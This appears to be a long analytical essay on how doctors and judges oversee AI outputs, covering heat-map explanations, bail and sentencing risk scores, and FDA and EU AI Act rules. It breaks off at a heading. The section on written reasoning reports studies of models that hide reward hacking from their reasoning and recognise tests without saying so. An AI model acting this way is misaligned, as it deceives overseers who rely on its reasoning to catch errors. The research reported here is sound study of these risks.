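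This kind of checking can raise accuracy a great deal. If reviewers always recognise a correct answer and solve the remaining cases themselves, the share of cases they get right is

a + (1 − a) × h

where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the reviewer's accuracy on the cases that the AI gets wrong. With software that is right 90% of the time and a doctor who is right in 85% of the remaining cases, the result is 98.5%. Even a poor AI can help. Fok and Weld imagine one that is right only 10% of the time, with explanations that always show whether it is right. A person who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% with it.

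A list of the factors behind a risk score can help a judge catch wrong inputs, but it cannot confirm the prediction. The judge might learn that a defendant's age and twelve earlier arrests raised the score. If some of those arrests belong to another man, the list could expose the mistake. But if every input is correct, the list cannot show whether the defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can confirm that at the hearing, and it will depend partly on later chance events.

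Explanations of this type can also mislead in two ways. A system can reach a wrong answer for a plausible reason, as when an AI rates a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, as when it correctly predicts that an 80-year-old has pneumonia but its heat map highlights bone. A doctor who notices the irrelevant highlight should ignore the prediction, but she still has to make the diagnosis herself, so the explanation has saved her no work.

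Fok and Weld sorted 29 tests from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to check the answer, and whether person and AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone:

| | Together better than either | Unclear benefit from the explanation | Not better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows checking | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation does not allow checking | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three unclear tests, people working with the AI also did better than either people or the AI alone when they saw only the AI's answers and stated confidence, without explanations. The explanations may therefore have added nothing.

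The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, which made it easier to find groups that fit. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers. The failures included all four tests on reoffending or pretrial detention and one on treating sepsis. A stronger test would have independent judges rate, before the experiment, how easy each explanation is to check.

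The heat map results fit the hypothesis fairly well. When a map highlights a suspected lesion, the radiologist can look at that spot and check for herself, but highlighting part of a lung is much less help to a hospital doctor deciding whether pneumonia or heart failure is the cause. Checking also takes knowledge, as Fok and Weld acknowledge and the study of false aneurysm marks illustrated.

### Written reasoning

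A language model can produce a written explanation of its answer, which gives a doctor more to check. For example, a chatbot's explanation for a diagnosis of pneumonia might list a fever, a raised white cell count and a shadow in the right lung. The doctor can compare these findings with the patient's record in a minute and catch any that are false. But the diagnosis can still be wrong when all three are true. If the patient also has a swollen leg, the cause may be a blood clot that has travelled to the lung. A doctor who checks only the findings in the explanation will miss this.

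The explanation may also be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what produced the answer. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the reviewer can use the explanation to check the answer. This is true of the maze, where the reviewer can confirm that a route is valid without knowing how the AI found it. Medical findings rarely settle a diagnosis so completely, so the doctor also reads the explanation to learn what the model considered. If the explanation misreports this, she may trust the model where it is unreliable.

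MGH's *The AI Black Box* (2025), a commentary on medical AI, warns that a model could give sound clinical reasons for each patient while its recommendations varied with insurance status or postcode. A hospital could discover this by comparing recommendations across many patients, but a doctor reading the reasons one patient at a time could not.

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, that penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The concern was "reward hacking", in which a model earns its training reward through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%.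 The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention its hacks less often.

If there were 1,000 hacks at the start, there would be about 1,260 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the written reasoning would rise from 112 to about 459. Someone who relied on that reasoning would find 888 hacks at first and about 801 later, and would conclude that the problem was shrinking. The run did not involve medical advice, but a similar risk could arise if a developer rewarded a medical model for reasoning that doctors found convincing. The model might learn to write more convincing arguments without improving how it reaches its answers.

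Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to find out what a model leaves out of its written output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one language model to describe in words another's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. A third model then tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The closer the match, the more information the description carried. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented a situation as a test, although its written output did not mention one.

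The method shows that written reasoning can omit something important, but its descriptions also need checking because the training explicitly rewards accurate reconstruction, not faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with independent methods, which a doctor could not do during a consultation.

A complete account of how a model reaches its answers would avoid the problem, but developers have not achieved one for their largest models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms, towards work that can improve safety within 18 months. Researchers have made more progress on translating models' internal activity into text than on producing a full account. Anthropic already uses such translation tools in its monitoring,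 but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main protection.

Lindsey also reports that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A hospital that relies on reading a chatbot's reasoning to catch errors could therefore find this check less effective after installing a more capable version.

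Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change of direction by December 2025. Cammarata is less doubtful about full accounts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most of the individual units in even very large networks, and that earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of fixable design problems. If he is right, developers could inspect their models much more thoroughly, but a doctor would still need a short account of one answer rather than a description of millions of units.

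### What weak explanations prove

These results weaken the case for requiring AI systems to provide explanations. A hospital that rejects a more accurate system because it lacks heat maps would give up correct diagnoses for an aid that may not help its doctors find the remaining errors. Rudin's alternative, a model simple enough to read, avoids unfaithful explanations but does not necessarily make errors easier to catch. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which people did not make significantly better decisions with readable models than with opaque models that had post hoc explanations.

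But these results don't show that experts can do without reasons. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw biased predictions without heat maps, even though they had plenty of other evidence. Adding heat maps did not prevent the harm, but the clinicians also needed help without them.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether better information would help. A plain warning that the model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80 might have helped the clinicians more than a heat map highlighting bone, because they could have checked the patient's age at once. Someone would first have to discover the bias, and the same heat maps could help with that. Fok and Weld suggest that explanations may be better suited to developing and auditing models than to making individual decisions. An engineer who looked through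 200 heat maps from older patients and kept finding bone highlighted could have the model corrected before any doctor used it.

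## What judges do with risk scores

Most experiments on explanations tested doctors or paid volunteers. Researchers who study judges have mostly asked the more basic question of whether judges decide better with a risk score than without one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate this question from how well the tool predicts and whether it predicts better than judges do. A tool can predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions, because they may ignore it or overrule it in the wrong cases.

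A judge can notice things that the tool's records leave out. The judge also has to turn a prediction into a decision, and may care about just punishment or deterrence as well as risk. So a judge who is lenient towards a high-scoring defendant may think the score is wrong, or may believe it and have another reason for leniency.

### Outcomes nobody can observe

To count a judge's mistakes, researchers need to know what each defendant would have done if released, but they can find this out only for the people the judge did release. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces this "selective labels" problem to the data coming from the same decision system that researchers hope to improve. Researchers can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for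 a reason that nobody recorded.

One way around the problem is to decide at random which hearings include a score. Here are invented results for two groups of 1,000 defendants, where "trouble" means a missed court date or a new arrest:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 750 | 740 |
| Released, then in trouble | 150 | 145 |
| Released, no trouble | 600 | 595 |

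People were assigned to the groups at random, so about the same number in each would have stayed out of trouble if released. Nobody knows that number, but the comparison doesn't require it. The judge released 600 of these people without the score and 595 with it, so the score led to five more needless detentions. It also led to five fewer releases that ended in trouble, so the total number of errors did not change.

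Researchers can also use differences in leniency between judges to estimate what would have happened if jailed defendants had been released, provided that cases are assigned to judges more or less at random. For example, a judge might release 80% of defendants. An algorithm with the same release rate would release the 80% with the lowest scores, including some whom judges jailed. Suppose that when judges release 85% of this low-scoring group, 10% of those released get into trouble, and that this rises to 11% when judges release 90% and 12% when they release 95%. If the trend continues, releasing the whole group would lead to trouble in 13% of cases. If 15% of the people the first judge released got into trouble, the algorithm would have done better without jailing more people. The weakness of this method is that the trend may not continue.

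Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that also used differences in judges' leniency. Judges released defendants with an estimated 75% risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, and they gave the current charge too much weight. In simulations, a machine-learning model reduced crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. But the simulations assumed that the model's recommendations took effect, and real judges can reject them.

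### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The first randomized field trial of a risk score took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. Soon after an arrest, a court official called a commissioner decides whether the person can leave on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or must first deposit cash bail. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses the person's age, current charge and criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, the risk that they will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A formula then turns these results into a recommendation. The commissioner received the PSA in a randomly chosen half of the hearings.

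Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. Their counts give these rates:

| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail imposed where the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond allowed where the PSA recommended it | 85% | 89% |

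Commissioners' decisions matched the PSA's recommendations 70% of the time even when they had not seen them, and showing them the recommendations raised the rate by less than six points. Most of the agreement was therefore not caused by the tool, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. Commissioners who saw a recommendation for cash bail rejected it in almost half of cases.

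Seeing the PSA made no significant difference to how many wrong decisions commissioners made, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. Following it automatically would have been worse, because it recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while commissioners who had not seen it imposed bail in 25%. Its harsher recommendations would have led to many more needless bail decisions, especially for non-white arrestees.

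*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not, so the commissioners clearly responded to the scores. Yet the PSA did not significantly change the rate of new offences, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Among all defendants, 28% in the PSA group and 27% in the other group committed a new offence.

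Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County. Bail also seems to have had little effect, since they estimate that it would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrestees. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented little crime.

The trial covered one county and one simple tool. The same officials decided cases with and without the PSA, so they may have applied what they learned from it to the cases without it, which would hide part of its effect. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), an official announced that the county would extend the tool to all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the trial's final report.

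### Departures from the score in Virginia

Judges have more reasons to depart from a risk score when sentencing than when deciding bail. In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies who had no record of violence. The tool recommended the lowest-scoring quarter for "diversion", which meant probation or, for people facing prison, possibly a shorter stay in jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges followed only 44% of these recommendations.

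The score still influenced sentences. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off, who were otherwise very similar. Those just above it, who got no recommendation for diversion, were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. But overall incarceration did not fall, apparently because judges treated the missing recommendation as a reason to be stricter, which cancelled out their leniency towards low scorers. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that reoffending declined.

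The *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) to a later version shows who received longer or shorter sentences than others with the same score, the same sentence recommended by the state's guidelines and the same judge. Converted into percentages, the differences are:

| Defendant | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
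| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

Judges' leniency towards young people conflicts with the tool. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier periods of adult incarceration add only nine. Young people do reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because the young seem less to blame. A researcher who measures only reoffending would count this leniency as bad overrides. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulate what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the tool. Fewer people would have been locked up, but young defendants would have received longer sentences.

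The longer sentences for Black defendants have no such justification. The comparison also adjusts for a second risk estimate that uses race as a predictor, so differences in predicted risk are unlikely to explain the gap. Facts missing from the data might explain some of it, and so might prosecutors, who influence the many sentences that result from plea deals. In the courts that responded most to the tool, Black defendants' sentences became about 17% longer relative to white defendants' after the tool was introduced. Black defendants had higher scores there, and judges were also more willing to overlook a high score if the defendant was white. Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag but are reluctant to generalise from it. Shang's *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (2025) reports a finding that New York City judges do not follow assessment recommendations and are not consistent across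 races.

The tool's influence in Virginia also faded. The jump in sentence length at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who received diversion fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. The novelty may have worn off, or judges may have decided that the tool was not useful. One Virginia judge, asked about risk assessment, replied, "I also don't go to psychics". By contrast, the radiologists who used software to find blood clots rejected fewer of its positive findings over time.

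### The few judges who improved on an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether a particular judge's overrides are any good, which the evidence above does not show. It covers 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic U.S. city. The law there lets bail judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, so mercy and punishment should matter less than in Virginia. The study compares each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, and uses differences in leniency between judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

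On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by picking cases to override at random. The remaining 10%, about six judges, did better.

Those six judges would be hard to identify in advance. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a court that monitored only override rates could not tell which reviewers were best. They also overrode it for defendants with similar records, and had similar experience and political affiliations. The one notable difference in background was that few of them had worked in law enforcement.

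Angelova and colleagues think the difference lies in how judges use information that the algorithm lacks. To test this, they trained a new model to imitate the judges' decisions from recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed this model, so the unrecorded information probably helped them. The weaker judges did worse than the model, probably because that information added noise to their decisions.

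Court files and a survey of the judges suggest what each group paid attention to:

- The better judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult.
- The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little.
- After an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable benefit.
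- In the survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and money.

These results give some support to the view that an expert can use a score as one aid among several. Complementarity occurred in court, but for only one judge in ten. It seems to come from relevant facts outside the score, though this explanation is tentative because so few judges succeeded.

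Stevenson and Doleac raise a different objection to such research. If bail judges also dislike jailing young people, whatever the law says, some of their apparent mistakes are deliberate. Angelova and colleagues found similar results within separate age groups, so leniency toward young defendants probably doesn't explain most of the poor overrides.

These results differ from those of the Dane County trial, where the officials did better than the tool. Much of the difference could come from the thresholds the researchers used. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA with its own, stricter threshold for bail, while Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's threshold until it released as many people as the judge did. A tool that ranks defendants well can still give bad recommendations if its threshold is too low. But the PSA also seems to have ranked people poorly in Dane County, so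 changing the threshold might not have been enough to fix its recommendations.

### Recommendations as cover

A judge may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The economist Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023) explains that from then on judges also received recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores were below a cut-off. In borderline cases, a recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, stresses that the predictions had not changed.

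Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official advice was to be lenient. The endocrinologist considering an unnecessary biopsy has a similar motive to follow an AI flag, but the flag pushes her to intervene more, whereas the recommendation made it safer for the judge to do less.

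Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders may have had the same effect. It could only lengthen the sentences that the guidelines allowed, yet sentences for rape became about 24% shorter after its introduction. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score could help them defend a lenient decision. That would explain the shorter sentences, but it is only a hypothesis.

Public pressure can also make judges harsher. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges seeking re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of missed court dates and new crimes hardly changed.

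A judge's agreement with a risk score is therefore poor evidence that the judge trusts it. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing at which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail from a man with several pending charges. The official called it "a close call" and said he would go along with the PSA, which favoured a signature bond. He may have found the assessment informative, or he may just have been glad to have something to settle the matter.

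### How judges differ from doctors

In the medical experiments, many doctors accepted wrong outputs. The field studies suggest that judges have a different problem. They often override the tool, but many of them do so in the wrong cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. In signal detection terms, most judges seem willing enough to override but poor at telling wrong outputs from right ones. This is consistent with Green's view that human oversight is unreliable, but it also means that simply urging judges to be more sceptical would not help.

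The contrast with medicine is only partial. The radiologists in the large chest X-ray experiment also gave the AI too little weight, and a judge who overrides 30% of recommendations could still accept some of the rest without thinking. The tools also differ in quality. The X-ray software had an AUC of 0.85, while the *Online Appendix* reports 0.58 for Virginia's tool. A reviewer should override a weak tool more often than a strong one, so some of the judges' resistance was probably reasonable.

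Laboratory studies of crime prediction fall in between. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked lay people to predict defendants' behaviour. Those who saw an algorithm's advice were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the algorithm. The advice also affected predictions about high-risk Black and white defendants differently. In another experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing advice. These participants saw only the recorded facts that the algorithm used, so they could not contribute what the best bail judges did.

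Judges also get lopsided feedback. They may read in the newspaper about a release decision that went wrong, but they never learn that someone in jail would have stayed out of trouble. This makes it harder for them to learn which of their overrides are mistakes. A radiologist can at least compare a rejected flag with a later scan.

### From simple scores to opaque systems

Almost all of this evidence comes from simple tools. The PSA and the Virginia score are weighted checklists, and a Virginia judge can see on the worksheet how a defendant's points add up. Opacity alone therefore does not explain why judges override scores often and unevenly. Being able to read the calculation also did not ensure that judges overrode scores well, which is evidence that publishing the COMPAS formula would not by itself make them better reviewers.

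A readable score can still help a judge who has aims other than prediction. A judge who regards youth as a reason for mercy can see on the Virginia worksheet that the tool counts youth against the defendant, and can correct for that. With a secret formula, the judge would not know how much to correct. The studies do not show how often judges use the worksheet this way, but counting prediction errors would not capture this benefit of openness.

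Little is known about how judges would treat a truly opaque model. They might dismiss it sooner because it gives them no reasoning to dispute, or defer to it because they cannot find a fault. Judges may never need such a model for the facts that courts usually record. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model that was more complex than the Virginia tool and used more inputs, but its AUC was only 0.591, compared with 0.579 for the Virginia tool.

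Language models can read material that a checklist leaves out, such as clinical reports. If they can extract useful predictions from it, judges will lose part of their advantage in information. In a limited test, Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an older open model, the PSA's inputs and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was harsher than the human officials and made more errors. This is weak evidence about what current models could do, because they are far more capable and Llama 3 received no case files. The instructions also asked for the decision before the explanation, so the explanation played no part in producing the decision, and a judge who found it convincing would have learned little about how the model reached that decision.

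Predicting a missed court date is also very different from many tasks courts might give a language model, such as summarising documents, finding precedents or drafting text. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi leave these tasks out of their review and point out that the legal correctness of an opinion is hard to measure. Researchers can check whether a defendant released on bail comes to court, but no later event shows whether a judge gave a precedent the right weight. The methods used to study risk scores therefore do not carry over to these tasks.

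Some of these outputs are easier to check than a risk score. A judge can look up a cited case in minutes and see whether it supports the argument. Omissions are harder to catch, because a judge who reads only a summary won't notice that it leaves out a witness. It may also matter whether judges assess the case before or after seeing the AI's output. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people made legal judgements with AI support that was sometimes wrong. When the support was wrong, people who had judged the case before seeing it stayed closer to what the testimonies indicated. Correct support shown first seemed to improve accuracy in one experiment, but not significantly in a second, larger one. Judges can assess the case first only if they have read the testimonies, and a summary is meant to spare them that reading.

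## What the law requires when a human makes the final decision

Judges and doctors remain responsible for their decisions, whatever software they consult. Some laws specify what a reviewer must be able to understand about a system, and others give the patient or defendant a right to information. Hardly any of these laws clearly require someone to explain why an opaque system produced a particular output.

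### The American test for medical software

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease normally counts as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that only advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Exempt software must meet four conditions:

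- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace;
- it works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines;
- it makes recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement;
- it enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

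Under the fourth condition, human review is part of the reason a product can go unregulated, so the meaning of "basis" matters. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it uses and its general method, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning. They should also describe the data behind the software, so that a doctor can judge whether the data represent her patients, and report how well it did in validation studies. The output should identify problems in the individual patient's data, such as a missing or corrupted value.

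One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Suppose the developer states that it tested the software mostly on men, and the screen shows that a female patient has no recorded blood pressure. Her doctor has two good reasons to discount the score, even without knowing how the software combines its inputs.

Most of this information describes the system as a whole, as a drug trial describes a drug, and Blackman and Veerapen think this is the kind of information a doctor needs. But the FDA also expects something closer to an explanation of each output. It gives the example of software that reads a patient's record, including the radiologist's report, and suggests what to do after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to think. The software still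 fails the fourth condition because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs or show that the development and validation data were independent, and because the doctor cannot find out which "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

The FDA considers these gaps together, so the example does not settle whether software would fail solely for not showing the doctor the key variables. The agency also does not require an interpretable model. A list of key variables might show that dense breast tissue and a sister's cancer led the software to suggest ultrasound, without showing how it weighed them. An opaque model with a post hoc list of factors could therefore qualify, although such lists can be wrong.

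The rules are less clear for language models. In a town hall recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said software built on them may qualify if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations. He did not say whether a model's written reasoning counts as that basis. The law firm Covington notes that the guidance does not directly address chatbots for clinicians, which leaves their developers uncertain.

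Another, more general weakness is that the test depends on what the developer intends and discloses, not on whether doctors catch more errors as a result. The FDA says some developers may need to test how people use their product, but at the town hall the official had no specific recommendations for such tests. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, biased predictions misled the clinicians despite the other evidence they had. A developer could supply everything on the FDA's list without making its users much better reviewers.

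### Emergencies and images

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because, in the FDA's view, a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The agency also says that urgency increases automation bias. It therefore treats an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device. Software that predicts heart trouble at some point in the future can escape regulation, but not if it predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours. The official at the town hall added that not every 24-hour prediction fails, and Covington notes that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical".

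The 2022 guidance excluded urgent uses under the third condition because it treated an alarm as an order. The new version gives a better reason, which is that a doctor who is free to ignore an alarm may still not have time to check whether she should. The FDA has also relaxed how it applies the third condition. It reads the law as requiring a list of options, but no longer intends to enforce this where only one recommendation or a single risk score is clinically appropriate. For such software, the doctor's ability to review the basis is an even more important safeguard.

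Software that analyses a medical image is a device even if a specialist can and does check every result. Transpara therefore needs the FDA's authorisation although a radiologist makes the decision, and it would still need it if it explained every score perfectly. Congress based this rule on the type of input, which corresponds only loosely to how hard the output is to review. A specialist can sometimes check a mark on a scan immediately, whereas a prediction based on ordinary records may be impossible to check when the decision is made.

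Exempt software may use a radiologist's written report or a summary of an authorised image program's findings, such as the number of places it marked. This leaves a gap in the rule, because a doctor reviewing the exempt software would see, for example, that the image program had marked twelve places, but not why.

The FDA can authorise an opaque device if it finds the evidence of safety and effectiveness sufficient. American law thus treats a professional's review and a regulator's scrutiny as partial substitutes. This is reasonable if products that nobody can review do reach the regulator, but the risk scores used in many emergency departments have never reached it.

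### What overseers must understand under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not offer this exchange. A "high-risk" system must meet the act's requirements on matters such as data quality and accuracy, and people must also be able to oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The provider, usually the developer, must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

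- understand its capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

A person can interpret an output correctly without knowing the reasons for it. For example, a judge can correctly read a COMPAS score as a ranking, not a probability, without knowing the formula. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as something to take into account if they are available. Article 13, which covers the instructions for use, requires information about accuracy, but it requires information that helps explain outputs only "where applicable". A provider of an opaque system therefore has a good argument that it can comply without explaining individual outputs, as long as it clearly describes what the system can do and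 where it fails.

Article 14's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little. In Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, warnings about a tool's limits did not help people identify its mistakes. A provider that prints a warning in the manual could claim to have met the duty, but the overseer might still accept as many wrong outputs as before.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces in video footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But national or EU law can exempt the police from this requirement if lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate. A single investigator's decision could then still lead to a wrongful arrest like the one in Detroit.

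The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses a system, which the act calls the deployer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These requirements resemble the four conditions that Duke Health summarised, but they do not mention time. A hospital could train its nurses well, give them full authority over sepsis alerts and still send them more alerts than they can read. To prevent this, a regulator would have to treat enough time as part of "necessary support".

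Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is short for medicine, since a tumour missed on a mammogram may not be found until the next screening, two or three years later. The article requires a period suited to the system's purpose, so a hospital would be wise to keep the logs longer.

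For courts, *Recital 61* of the act adds that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". This requires a person to decide, but does not establish whether that person can supervise the software. *Judges-in-the-loop* concludes that oversight under the act is too big a task for the judges who review individual outputs, and proposes involving judges in another way. The conclusion is plausible, because a judge who sees only her own cases would struggle to notice a pattern of errors.

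### Which court tools count, and from when

An annex to the act lists high-risk uses, including helping judges to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives as examples software that drafts judgments and software that picks out precedents and suggests how they apply to the facts. Transcribing a hearing is not high-risk, and neither is building a timeline from the evidence, which the Commission regards as organising material without evaluating it. Excluding timelines is questionable, because a judge may rely on the timeline instead of reading every document and would then not notice an event that it left out.

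The Commission's court examples do not include a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The annex covers such scores separately when law enforcement authorities use them, and the act's definition of those authorities includes bodies that carry out criminal penalties. A probation service that prepared a COMPAS report would therefore probably fall under the act, but this is less certain if a court ran the software itself. The act also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime.

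Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for listed uses would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026. The new dates are:

| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
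|---|---|
| Listed uses, including those in courts | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A system counts as "older" if the provider put it on the market before the date that would otherwise apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same model. If a company sells a scan reader to one private clinic in July 2028, it can sell the same design to other private clinics for years without meeting Article 14. Because the exemption ends when the design changes significantly, the company also has a reason to put off improvements.

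### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives some rights to people affected by a decision. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents or a specific law allows it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved, at least when the decision is automated.

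Green objected that an organisation can evade such laws by having a clerk approve every output. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the detailed calculation secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

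The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA could explain the score but would not have to, because it had not decided anything, while the lender had made the decision but could not explain the score. The same problem arises when a vendor refuses to tell a hospital how its software works.

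The court did not say how much reliance is too much. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case, but a high rate of agreement can overstate a score's influence. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with poor scores. If it would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their income, the score changed only five decisions, but if it would have refused only 30, the score changed 65. Officials in Dane County likewise often made the decision that a recommendation called for when they had not seen it. To find out whether people draw strongly on a score, an investigator needs to know what they would have decided without it.

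The ruling's scope is also uncertain. It concerned a company that sends scores to other organisations, whereas a hospital may run the software on its own computers. If triage nurses there followed the score almost automatically, a patient could argue that their approval was a formality and that the software had decided. The hospital would answer that the nurses also looked at the patient. The EU's data protection supervisor warns against assuming that a person's presence is a sufficient safeguard (EDPS, 2025). That warning favours examining what the nurses did.

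Defendants in criminal cases have weaker rights. A separate EU directive governs personal data that police, prosecutors and courts use in dealing with crime. It also restricts fully automated decisions, but its right of access does not expressly include information about a system's logic, so a defendant can have a less clear right to learn how a score works than someone refused credit.

### What an explanation has to contain

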